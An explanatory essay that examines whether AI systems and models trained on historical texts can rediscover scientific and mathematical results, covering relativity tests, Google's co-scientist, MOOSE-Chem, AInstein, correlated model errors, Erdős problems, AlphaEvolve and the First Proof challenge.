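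Part of the weakness is a matter of style. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in the language of about 1800, GPT-1900's score rose from 32 to 36 percent, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66 to 54. That still left a large gap of 18 points between them.

talkie has a useful comparison, a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation but trained on web pages. The twin did better on most tests. Removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the difference, and the two were similar on basic language and number tasks. A twin could help to interpret a failed discovery test. If a twin that had read about relativity still couldn't apply the theory, the model would be too small whatever its texts contained. If the twin could, the historical model's failure would mean more.

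Larger models need more text, but the amount written before 1911 is fixed. Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. In April 2026 they were training a model at the level of GPT-3, which preceded ChatGPT, and hoped to release it that summer. A cutoff of 1911 would leave less text, and current AI systems are far more capable than the ChatGPT of 2022. Unless developers learn to train strong models on much less text, the historical record may be too small for a convincing test.

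The training text also has to include the right languages. Einstein published mainly in German, while talkie and TypewriterLM were trained mostly or only on English text. Nearly 98 percent of TypewriterLM's text came from one collection of Harvard library books, and 0.13 percent came from a collection of Royal Society scientific papers. A model trained on this text may lack evidence that was available to Einstein.

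### Could a language model make Einstein's leap?

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, gives a reason to expect failure even from a much larger model. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. *Induction* finds a general rule in many cases. *Deduction* works out what follows from given assumptions. *Abduction* proposes an explanation for something puzzling. His argument is roughly this:

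1. Einstein couldn't have found general relativity by induction, because the observations fitted Newton's theory almost perfectly. The one known exception was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan.
2. He couldn't have deduced the theory's basic assumptions, because deduction starts from assumptions.
3. He must therefore have reached them by abduction. He imagined someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable from the inside.
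4. This took a physical sense of falling. Language models only have text, so they can't make the same leap.

Zahavy accepts that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that he also accepts that models can choose the most plausible explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does with a set of symptoms. Hla's photoelectric prompt requires little more than such a choice. Zahavy thinks the missing step, inventing an explanation that no text contains, will require *world models*, simulated environments in which a program can act and observe what happens.

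The first step of the argument is strong against a program that learns only by reducing its prediction errors, because such a program would have had almost no error to reduce. But the fact that every object falls with the same acceleration was another clue. It means that the mass that resists a push is equal to the mass that gravity pulls on. Loránd Eötvös had confirmed this to about one part in a billion, and Newton's theory gave no reason for it. A learner that looked for unexplained coincidences would have had this one to investigate.

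Newton's theory of gravity also conflicted with special relativity, because gravity acts instantly at any distance in Newton's theory. Zahavy grants that an AI could notice such a contradiction in the scientific literature, but he distinguishes noticing it from knowing how to resolve it.

Zahavy's fourth step has the least support. Einstein's account of his own thinking is evidence of how one person reached the idea, but another learner might reach it differently. Old books contain many descriptions of falling, lifts and moving ships, and a learner may not need sensations as well. Zahavy didn't test any models. He cites the finding by Vafa and colleagues that a network can predict orbits without learning Newton's law, but later work traced part of that failure to how the network received its numbers.

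Hassabis's test wouldn't settle this dispute, because of its date. Most of the leap was already in print by 1911:

| Year | Einstein's step | Available by 1911? |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 | Special relativity | Yes |
| 1907 | Gravity and acceleration are equivalent | Yes |
| 1912–13 | With Marcel Grossmann, he describes gravity by curved geometry | No |
| 1915 | Final equations, which explain Mercury's orbit | No |

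A system with a cutoff of 1911 could read about the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in Einstein's papers. It would still have to connect gravity with curved geometry, find the equations and check them. Much of that is deductive work, which Zahavy thinks a model could do. In 1913, Grossmann had nearly the right equations but rejected them because he mistakenly thought they didn't agree with Newton's law when gravity is weak. The error delayed Einstein by two years, and a program that checks calculations reliably might avoid it. A test of whether a system could make the leap to the equivalence of gravity and acceleration would need texts that stop before 1907.

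Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, argue that the difficulty for AI is asking the right question. They divide discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws, and new mathematical frameworks or principles such as general relativity. They list AI discoveries of the first two kinds but put a question mark for the third. In their rough history, physicists went from predicting patterns to finding laws, and then to explaining those laws by principles. AI has gone the other way, from programs such as BACON that produced formulas to networks that predict the weather or the shapes of proteins without an explicit theory.

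Shalyt and colleagues attribute this direction to what people have chosen to build, so it doesn't show that AI can't invent principles. They also admit that human history was less tidy than their outline. James Clerk Maxwell first worked out his theory of electromagnetism with an imagined mechanism of spinning vortices, which physicists later dropped while keeping the equations. But their point about questions applies to the discovery tests. When researchers gather the evidence in a prompt and ask which assumption is wrong, they don't test the skill that Shalyt and colleagues think is missing.

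### Counting the rivals

If a large model reached relativity with no later text leaked into its training data, that would show that the idea was reachable from what people knew at the time. Whether the idea was unavoidable would depend on whether other successful learners also reached it or found an alternative.

Special relativity had a serious rival in a theory developed by Hendrik Lorentz. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light along two perpendicular paths to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light waves. They detected no such motion. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists continued to believe in the ether. Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shorten in the direction of travel, just enough to cancel the expected signal. The developed form of his theory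 makes the same predictions as special relativity, so no experiment can decide between them. Physicists came to prefer Einstein's version because it doesn't need an undetectable ether.

A system passes if its answer is "formally equivalent" to the historical discovery, but it is unclear whether Lorentz's theory would count. If it does, a pass doesn't show that the system reached Einstein's idea, and if it doesn't, a system can fail with a theory that predicts everything equally well. The model in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* identified relativity from its algebra alone, so a modern AI judge might also favour the answer in its training data.

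General relativity had rivals too. In 1913, the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that was consistent with special relativity and much simpler than Einstein's. It gave the wrong drift for Mercury's orbit, but so did Newton's theory, and astronomers had an explanation for the discrepancy. Nordström's theory also predicted that gravity doesn't bend light, but observations of a solar eclipse contradicted this in 1919. A capable learner with only the evidence available in 1911 could reasonably have stopped at a theory like Nordström's.

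An invented result shows why one success isn't enough. Imagine 100 independent runs:

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Einstein's theory | 30 |
| A different theory that fits the available evidence equally well | 30 |
| No adequate theory | 40 |

A developer who made only one of these 100 runs would have a 30 percent chance of getting relativity, and could then truthfully announce that AI had rediscovered it, even though half of the successful learners would have found something else. The 40 failures matter less to whether capable learners reach the same ideas, because an idea can be hard to reach and still be the one that every successful learner finds.

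History provides only one much-discussed second attempt at discovering general relativity. The mathematician David Hilbert was working towards the theory's equations in November 1915, when Einstein completed them. But Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory that summer, so he began with most of the same assumptions.

For one of its other tests, the Alloy Benchmark, ARIA makes 50 attempts with each model and configuration to see how much the results vary and how attempts fail. Training fifty separate historical models would be expensive, and fifty conversations with one model would all depend on the same training texts. A few models trained on different texts, such as one on German and another on English, would be more informative. Developers could also vary the cutoff date. Luo and colleagues mention a family of models called Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. If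 an idea became common only in models trained on a particular publication, that would show the discovery depended on it.

Turing's 1936 paper would suit such an experiment because Alonzo Church reached the same result in a different form. A model with talkie's cutoff would have a harder task than they did, because its training data would not include Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem, which both of them reworked. If capable models still succeeded, researchers could count how many found Church's version, Turing's version, or a new one.

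## Current language models and findings kept from them

Models trained only on old texts are still too weak for their failures to mean much. Researchers can instead test a strong current model on a finding it shouldn't have read, either because the finding is unpublished or because it appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. But such a model has read much of what the discoverers had read, which can include their own earlier papers, and those may contain most of the answer.

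### Google's co-scientist and the stolen tails

The best-known case concerns *phages*, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage keeps its DNA in a head and injects it through a tail, which determines which bacteria the phage can enter, as O'Hare explains in *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*. Phages have parasites of their own, pieces of DNA that live in bacteria and use a phage's machinery to spread. One family, the *cf-PICIs*, occurs in more than 200 species of bacteria. Cf-PICIs build their own heads but have no tails. José Penadés, Tiago Dias da Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London spent years working out how cf-PICIs move between species. They found that cf-PICIs attach their heads to tails from different kinds of phage, which lets them enter different bacteria.

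In 2024, before the team had published this, Penadés asked Google's AI co-scientist how cf-PICIs could spread across bacterial species (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*). In this system, some language-model agents search the literature and propose hypotheses, others criticise or combine them, and a ranking stage compares the hypotheses in simulated debates.

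Within two days the system returned five ranked explanations, and the first was the one the team had found. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, Penadés wondered whether his computer had been compromised and emailed Google, which confirmed that the system had not seen his results. In a BBC interview quoted in Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), Costa called the main hypothesis "a mirror of the experimental results".

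A match in first place is better evidence than a match somewhere on the list. If each of five independent hypotheses had a 0.2 chance of being right, at least one would be right 67 percent of the time, but the first would be right only 20 percent of the time. Comparing the co-scientist's two days with the team's several years is less fair, because the team spent much of that time on experiments to prove the mechanism, while the co-scientist only proposed it.

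The question contained fewer clues to the answer than Galileo's pendulum table would have, because the team had asked it before they knew the answer. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* describes the topic as one they had been pondering for over ten years.

### What earlier papers had given away

The result was unpublished, but most of its parts were in print. Cf-PICIs belong to a larger group called PICIs, which Penadés had studied for years:

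- **They travel in phage-like particles.** Fillol-Salom, Martínez-Rubio and colleagues (2018), in *Phage-inducible chromosomal islands are ubiquitous within the bacterial universe*, reported that PICIs pack their DNA into infectious particles like those of phages.
- **They take over phage machinery.** Fillol-Salom, Bacarizo and colleagues (2019), in *Hijacking the Hijackers*, showed PICIs in the bacterium *E. coli* redirecting a phage's packaging for their own benefit.
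- **They can use several phages.** The review *Phage-mediated horizontal gene transfer and its implications for the human gut microbiome* lists this as known.
- **They cross between species.** *Pirating conserved phage mechanisms promotes promiscuous staphylococcal pathogenicity island transfer* identified PICIs in two species of *Staphylococcus* that differed in only 3 of 13,847 letters of DNA. It suggested that PICIs probably cross between species all the time by exploiting mechanisms that many phages share.
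- **Cf-PICIs have no tails.** Penadés's group reported this in 2023, and the title of their paper already stated that these elements steal phage tails to spread.

The co-scientist searched the web and research papers, so it could find all of this. It still had to propose that the tails come from many different phages, and that this is how cf-PICIs get into new species. That is a small inference for someone who knows that the parasite needs a stolen tail, that its relatives use several phages, and that the tail determines the host.

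The match is therefore a partly independent rediscovery. It is some evidence that the published facts pointed towards this answer, as Ogburn and Thomas would have expected once the preconditions were in place. But one case that became famous because it succeeded can't show how often such systems reach unpublished findings. Measuring that would require testing them on a fixed list of findings and counting the misses.

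### Chemistry papers from after the cutoff

*MOOSE-Chem* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used 51 papers in chemistry and materials science, 27 of them from *Nature* or *Science*. All 51 went online after January 2024. The model, GPT-4o, had training data up to October 2023, which could not have included them.

Doctoral students in chemistry divided each paper into three parts. The *background* was the research question and a survey of existing methods. The *inspirations*, usually one to three, were pieces of earlier work that nobody had connected with the question in this way. The *hypothesis* combined the two. The students also prepared a stricter version of each background, because an insightful question can contain hints about the answer.

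The system first searches a list of papers for inspirations. It then combines each one with the background in several ways, criticises and revises the results, and merges the best parts. Finally, it rates the hypotheses and repeats the process with the highest-rated ones.

Yang and colleagues tested it under two conditions. In the easier one, they supplied the right inspirations, and the system only had to combine them with the background. In the harder one, it had to find them in a list of 300 papers. Experts compared the best hypotheses with the published ones on a scale from 0 to 5, based on how many of the key points they shared. The match rate depends greatly on the score that counts as a match:

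| Minimum for a match | Inspirations supplied | Inspirations hidden among 300 papers |
|---|---|---|
| One key point, used similarly (score 2) | 49 of 51 | 37 of 51 |
| Two key points (score 3) | 43 of 51 | 21 of 51 |
| Three key points, or all of them (score 4) | 21 of 51 | 2 of 51 |
| The same, with no obvious flaws in what was added (score 5) | 9 of 51 | 0 of 51 |

In the harder condition, the system rediscovered 73 percent, 41 percent, 4 percent or none of the findings, depending on the standard. Yang and colleagues consider a score of 3 already very high, and conclude that the system rediscovered many hypotheses that closely match the originals. But a hypothesis with two of the three key points may lack the one that made the discovery work. As with the networks that added on a clock, anyone claiming agreement has to specify the level of detail, and a loose description may also fit rival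 hypotheses. It would help to know how chemists who hadn't read the papers would score on the same scale.

### Who decides that two hypotheses match

The scores depend as much on who judges as on the standard used. In the easier condition, GPT-4o gave the best hypothesis a 5 for 28 of the 51 papers, while the experts did so for 9. In the harder condition, GPT-4o's scores for the best hypothesis averaged 4.02, while the experts' averaged 2.06. A score near 4 means the hypothesis covers nearly all the key points, and a score near 2 means it covers one.

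In the harder condition, the experts scored only the four hypotheses for each paper that GPT-4o had rated closest to the published answer. This was a reasonable way to save the experts' time, but it means the results measure the system's best output, as chosen by a judge that had the answer.

Some judges have no published answer to compare with, so a high score from them is not evidence of a rediscovery. The instructions for one such judge, in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), define a hypothesis's probability by how believable it sounds and add that a probable hypothesis "should be intuitive". That standard would have counted against Einstein's idea that moving clocks run slow, though it may be sensible for rating everyday proposals.

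### Generating a finding and picking it out

MOOSE-Chem's model had to recognise good ideas on a list, which is easier than thinking of them. From the list of 300 papers it kept 12, which included 84 percent of the right inspirations on average, compared with 4 percent for a random choice. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that language models may already contain connections that no scientist has noticed.

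However, they had put every necessary paper on the list themselves. The 51 problems together required about 120 papers, and the rest were chosen at random from highly cited chemistry papers in *Nature*. When they lengthened the list to 3,000, the model did slightly better, keeping 87 percent of the right inspirations in the top 4 percent. The extra papers were probably easy to rule out. A chemist looking for an inspiration has no such list and may not know which field to search.

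The system was much worse at recognising which of its hypotheses were right. In a separate test, it generated about 150 hypotheses for each problem and ranked them. On a scale where 0 is the top of the ranking and 1 is the bottom, hypotheses that GPT-4o scored 5 for similarity to the published one had an average position of 0.489. Those that used none of the right inspirations averaged 0.503. Both figures are close to the middle, so the ranking would have been little more useful than a random order to a chemist who didn't know the answer. The co-scientist, by contrast, ranked its match first, which makes that case impressive despite the hints in the literature.

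In *Hakken*, Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues (2026) describe a Sony AI program of the same name. It is given two biomedical terms, such as a drug and a disease, and only has to pick which of 23 kinds of relation hold between them. They trained it on relations first published by 2020 and tested it on later ones. But part of Hakken is a language model that another company released in May 2024 without stating its training cutoff. Besold and colleagues call leakage through this model very unlikely, though they can't exclude it. Leakage seems more likely than they suggest, since a model from 2024 was probably trained on many papers from the years in the test. It is less of a concern in their laboratory work, where they tested three predictions that they could not find in the literature and confirmed two.

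### Solving a problem in another way

A system that misses the published idea may have failed, or it may have found a different solution that works. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) distinguished these outcomes using 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. One language model rewrote each paper's abstract as a problem without its solution. A second proposed a solution, and critics sent it back for revision until it passed. A judge, also a language model, decided whether the proposal was feasible and complete, and whether it matched the published solution.

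| Model that proposed solutions | Solved the problem | Matched the published solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70–74% | 17–19% |
| Qwen-235B | 39–44% | 7–8% |
| Mistral-24B | 31–35% | 6–7% |

Each range covers three different critics. If both columns are shares of all the problems, about three-quarters of the best model's successful solutions differed from the published ones. Mishra and colleagues conclude that most research problems have good solutions other than the published one. As in the example with invented numbers at the start, these differing solutions are misses by a capable learner, which are strong evidence that an idea is contingent.

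The evidence depends on the claim that the alternatives work, but nobody built or tested any of them. The judge models agreed fairly well on how often solutions matched, but much less on how often they would work. When the researchers replaced one judge model with another, Qwen-235B's success rate rose from 44 to 67 percent, while its rate of matches stayed at about 8 percent. The other two models' success rates also rose.

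Human judges had difficulty too. Mishra and colleagues asked 20 AI researchers to compare model solutions with published ones from ICLR 2026, without knowing which was which. In 73.5 percent of the comparisons where they had a preference, the researchers thought the model's proposal solved the problem better. But they hardly agreed with each other. A common measure of agreement is *kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

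The measure of agreement between judges is 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.16 for judgments of whether a proposal solved the problem.

GPT-OSS-120B's training data runs to June 2024, and some of the ICLR 2025 papers may have been online by then. But leakage would increase the number of matches, so it can't explain the main finding that there were so few.

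The models tended to miss methods that borrow an idea from another field. One published method made AI agents faster by borrowing a trick from computer processors, which start on the next step before it is clear whether that step will be needed. Both models tested on this problem suggested more ordinary improvements, such as storing earlier results. Mishra and colleagues think that language models learn methods together with their usual uses, but have trouble applying an idea from one field in another. If so, some of the misses are due to a weakness of these models rather than to the problems having many good solutions.

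### Predicting what astronomers would work on

Mao's *historical backtesting*, published in August 2026, tests the questions a system asks rather than its answers. The system may look up only papers from before a chosen date, and it writes a set of research questions that nobody may change afterward. The tester then finds the eight later papers closest to each question. A judge decides whether those papers answer the question, make progress on it, restate it or do not address it, and also records whether they refute the assumption behind it.

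In a pilot, a program mapped the evidence in astronomy papers up to the end of 2020 and wrote ten questions, all of which later papers addressed. In one, the program challenged the claim that a distant planet, HD 209458b, has very little water. Three later analyses refuted that claim.

Mao's larger trial showed, though, that taking up a question is a loose standard. Later papers took up 96 percent of the questions that a language model wrote by itself, but also 73 percent of those that a program made by filling in templates at random. They answered only 15 percent of the language model's questions and 11 percent of the random ones. They answered 39 percent of the questions from the best approach, which started from contradictions and gaps in the older evidence.

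The rules control what a system looks up, but not what it learned in training, so a model trained on papers from 2021 can still draw on them when a tester sets the cutoff at 2020. Mao therefore repeated the test with four cutoffs between 2010 and 2024. At the last cutoff, all the later papers were newer than the model's training data. If the model had been recalling discoveries, later papers should have answered more of its questions at the early cutoffs, but the rate was about the same at all four. The model's wording was closer to the later literature than the other methods' wording was, so it seems to have learned what a field tends to discuss rather than what it would find. This result is reassuring only for broad questions, because a model asked for a specific explanation may still recall the published one.

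Only findings that have not yet been made are completely safe from leakage. Mao has published 200 questions, fixed on 17 August 2026, so that testers can score the answers against papers from 2027 to 2030.

### What agreement among models is worth

When several language models propose the same hypothesis, their agreement suggests that the evidence forces it only if models rarely agree when the evidence leaves the question open. In Mao's study, two people independently labelled the fate of 90 questions and agreed with a kappa of only 0.17, while leading language models agreed with each other at 0.60. Yet the models agreed with the professional human annotator only about as well as the two people agreed with each other. Researchers who had checked one model against another would have thought the labels much more reliable than they were.

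Shared wrong answers are useful evidence because the truth doesn't explain why models agree on them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. With four options, random choice among the three wrong ones would give 33 percent. One pair with no publicly known connection chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, which made up about 22 percent of all the questions. Models with features in common agreed more on their errors. More accurate models did too, so shared errors may not disappear as models improve.

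The earlier *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options, and if the models had chosen among them at random, the most popular one would have received about 23 percent of the choices. Its share ranged from about 23 percent to 100 percent. Some of this agreement may not be shared error, because an official answer that every model rejects could itself be wrong.

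*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found even stronger agreement. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5 percent. If 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right on 99.6 percent of questions with two options, but shared errors remove most of that benefit.

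Similarity is harder to measure in open-ended answers because there are no fixed options. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different language models give very similar answers even when a question has many good ones. In its best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time mostly called it a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined the evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). When they labelled what each response compared time to, the responses did not fall into two groups. They also objected that the original study had compared answers to one question with answers to unrelated questions, since any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Some extra similarity remained after they allowed for this, and changing the instructions reliably made the answers more varied.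 They leave open whether the effect is real, so the evidence from wrong answers is firmer.

At these rates, a second model adds little evidence. With the invented numbers from the start, one model's match favours "forced" over "contingent" by 0.9 to 0.2, or 4.5 to 1. If a second model repeats the first one's choice on contingent ideas 60 percent of the time, as on the leaderboard, its match multiplies that ratio by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. At the 87 percent of the Colombian test, the factor is 1.03, which is practically no change. The true rate for scientific hypotheses is probably lower, because a research problem has many more possible wrong answers than a multiple-choice question. But nobody can treat the models as independent without measuring that rate.

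In one of AInstein's successes, for example, the problem was to build a computer memory for data arranged in hierarchies, like a family tree. GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral-24B both proposed the same approach as the published paper, extending a known type of memory network to hyperbolic space, a curved geometry with room for many branches. The two models used different coordinates for that space, and Mishra and colleagues present the result as two models independently reaching the same insight. However, machine-learning researchers have used hyperbolic space for hierarchies since at least 2017, and both models were very probably trained on text about it. Their agreement is weak evidence that the problem itself leads learners to the idea, since both models could have got it from the same literature.

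## Mathematics: machine proofs that repeat known results

A correct proof settles a mathematical statement for good, without the experiments that a hypothesis in chemistry needs. A *theorem* is a statement that somebody has proved, a *proof* is the argument for it, and *concepts* are the definitions that both rely on. One theorem can have many proofs. Euclid showed that there is no largest prime number by multiplying primes together and adding 1. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler proved the same theorem by showing that if there were only finitely many primes, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … would be finite, but it grows without limit.

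Proving the same theorem is weak evidence that two learners reach the same ideas, because any two solvers who correctly answer the same yes-or-no question must agree, whatever their methods. Finding the same proof is stronger evidence, and developing the same concepts without being given them is stronger still.

### Erdős problems that people had already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and left hundreds of unsolved problems in scattered places. In early 2023, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them for his own use and put the list on a website. By the end of October 2025, the list had 1,105 problems, of which 685 were labeled "open".

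That month, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that others had already published.

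GPT-5 found these solutions by searching the literature rather than proving anything, so they were not rediscoveries. The search was still useful. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that "open" usually meant at least one professional had searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on problems that were already solved.

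A proof that a model writes without naming a source is harder to classify if somebody later finds a similar one in print, because the model may have worked it out or remembered it. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public wiki to track AI work on Erdős problems, and it has a separate category for such cases. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, counted the problems in each category. The wiki is no longer updated, and its data end on 30 June 2026.

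| What the AI did | Problems |
|---|---|
| Worked mostly alone; nobody has found a comparable earlier result | 57 |
| Worked mostly alone; somebody found a comparable result afterwards | 24 |
| Worked mostly alone, building on results known beforehand | 37 |
| Worked with people who contributed significantly | 116 |
| Searched the literature | 77 |
| Rewrote a result in a form that a computer can check | 184 |

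The wiki has 86 entries in which an AI worked mostly alone and nobody knew of an earlier result. In 25 of them (29 percent), covering 24 problems, a comparable earlier result was found afterwards, so these may be rediscoveries. The other 61 entries cover 57 problems. The 29 percent share may rise, because people can still find old proofs. But the wiki mixes complete, partial, incorrect and unverified solutions, and it doesn't record how many problems AI systems tried without success.

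The survey also describes a more systematic search by Feng and colleagues, who used AI to screen 700 problems marked "open". They classed 13 as addressed. Eight of these already had a solution in the literature, and the solutions to the other five seemed to be new.

One reason for so much overlap is that many of these problems were easy but neglected. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes many of those that AI solved as obscure, forgotten until the website made them popular, and solvable with small changes to well-known techniques. It names problems 90, 146 and 183 as clear exceptions. If a problem needs only a standard technique, a model trained on that technique and a person who learned it at university will probably find much the same proof. Their agreement then reflects their shared training as much as the problem.

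Old solutions can also be hard for people to find. Google's Gemini found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper solved problem 1089, apparently without the author noticing. A language model may have trained on papers that no specialist remembers, so a failed search by experts doesn't rule out leakage. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a set of problems for testing whether AI can rediscover recent results, removed one problem after its answer turned out to be in the literature already.

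### Problem 728: a new theorem by an old method

In January 2026, problem 728 became the first Erdős problem widely recognised as solved by an AI system on its own, with no earlier solution known. The system combined OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle, a program from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Users of Bloom's site had still helped by working out what Erdős meant to ask, because his wording allowed trivial answers.

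The problem concerns factorials, such as 4! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4. It asks whether *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)! for infinitely many choices of *a*, *b* and *n* in which *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by an amount that grows like the logarithm of *n*. The proof in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) runs roughly as follows:

1. **Simplify the question.** Let *a* = *m*, *b* = *m* + *k* and *n* = 2*m*. Write C(*x*, *y*) for the number of ways to choose *y* things from *x*. The condition is now that C(*m* + *k*, *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*). For *m* = 5 and *k* = 2, it says that 21 divides 252, which is true.
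2. **Count carries.** By a nineteenth-century theorem of Ernst Kummer's, a prime *p* divides C(2*m*, *m*) as many times as there are carries when *m* is added to itself in base *p*. In base 3, the number 5 is written 12, and adding 12 to 12 produces two carries. And 252 is 2² × 3² × 7, with exactly two factors of 3.
3. **Look at a typical number.** In a typical *m*, about half the digits produce a carry, so C(2*m*, *m*) has many factors of each small prime. C(*m* + *k*, *k*) has many only if an unusually high power of the prime divides one of the numbers from *m* + 1 to *m* + *k*, which is rare.
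4. **Rule out the exceptions.** The exceptions for all the relevant primes together are too few to cover every number between *M* and 2*M*. Some *m* in that range therefore works for every prime at once.

Carl Pomerance had used much the same approach, counting carries, in a 2015 paper to prove that for any fixed *k*, the number *m* + *k* divides C(2*m*, *m*) for almost every *m*. Erdős had also studied the divisors of these binomial coefficients. The machine's theorem goes further because *k* grows with *m* and the proof handles a whole product of numbers together. A forum participant who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was said to have solved searched for one here and found none.

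The theorem appears to be new, but the main idea of its proof was already known. Pomerance's paper had been in print for about ten years, and the model had very probably trained on it or on texts that discuss it. Perhaps any good solver would count carries, since Kummer's theorem turns a question about factors into one about digits. This case can't show whether that is true, because the model could have learned the approach from people.

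The machine's solution to Problem 897 was a closer match, as it turned out to be essentially identical to one already in the literature. But the closer the match, the more likely it is that the model reproduced the proof from its training data, so this case is not necessarily stronger evidence of convergence.

### AlphaEvolve and equal scores

In some mathematical problems, the goal is to find an object with the best possible score, such as the densest packing or the shortest calculation. Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, for these problems. A language model rewrites a program that constructs the object, a second program scores the result, and the best versions go back to the language model for further changes.

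DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of them and improved on it in about 20 percent. On a separate set of 54 targets for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), it matched the record 38 times, beat it 14 times and fell short twice. Later that year, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner reported that AlphaEvolve had matched the best known results on most of a set of 67 problems and improved on several.

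A program that matches a known score is more likely to have found the known construction when few constructions reach that score. The usual way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a scheme with seven, and mathematicians later proved that every seven-multiplication scheme is Strassen's in different coordinates. A program that reaches seven must have found his scheme. For 3-by-3 matrices, the record is 23, which AlphaEvolve matched. Researchers know more than 17,000 essentially different schemes with 23 multiplications, so matching the record gives almost no evidence about whether AlphaEvolve found the same scheme as any person.

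Nobody knows whether 23 is the minimum. Several methods may stop there because it is, or because they share a weakness. AlphaEvolve's language model had also probably trained on papers describing many of the record constructions. Its improvements on those records can't have come from such papers, but they also don't match any human result.

### First Proof

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set out to test AI on questions whose answers were not available anywhere. In February 2026, they published ten questions from their own research. They had already answered each one with a proof of about five pages or less, and kept the proofs encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions.

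The mathematicians had also run their own tests with Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The best answers to two of the ten questions were correct, or essentially so. Afterwards they compared the best machine attempts with their own proofs:

| Author of the question | Result | Comparison with the author's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Hairer | Not an acceptable proof | Quoted a brief sketch from his own website |
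| Andrew Blumberg | Correct statement, incomplete proof | Both closely followed the same earlier paper |
| Mohammed Abouzaid | Flawed but repairable | Same first step, then a more laborious route |
| Joe Kileel | Essentially correct | Same equations, different proof that they work |
| Tamara Kolda | Correct | Faster method than hers, with its main idea in a 2016 paper |

Kileel had asked whether a certain kind of equation could detect a pattern in a large collection of numbers. The model chose exactly the same equations as he had but used a quite different argument to show that they work, which makes this the clearest example of partial agreement. However, his earlier paper had solved a simpler version of the problem, which would have given a strong hint to a model that had encountered it.

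On other questions the models tried approaches that could not succeed. Shmuel Weinberger pointed out that their proofs for his question used only two properties of the spaces involved, and that a known example has both properties but does not satisfy the conclusion, so no proof using only those properties could work.

By the end of the public trial, AI systems had together solved at least six of the ten questions, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. But it was sometimes unclear how much people had guided the systems.

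For the second batch, in May and June 2026, the organisers ran the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four systems on ten new problems, in which 30 experts judged the solutions. For seven problems, at least one solution was correct or needed only minor changes.

One of these problems, from Richard Schwartz, was about Möbius bands, the one-sided loops made by twisting a strip and joining its ends. Schwartz's proof was still secret, but he had already published a proof for a similar problem that contained most of the method. Three systems solved the new problem, all by adapting the published proof. Two of them even reused its labels B, T, D and H without citing the paper.

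The three successful systems ran mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, so their agreement is little stronger as evidence than agreement between repeated runs of one model. The fourth system, which used a Gemini model, did not solve the problem.

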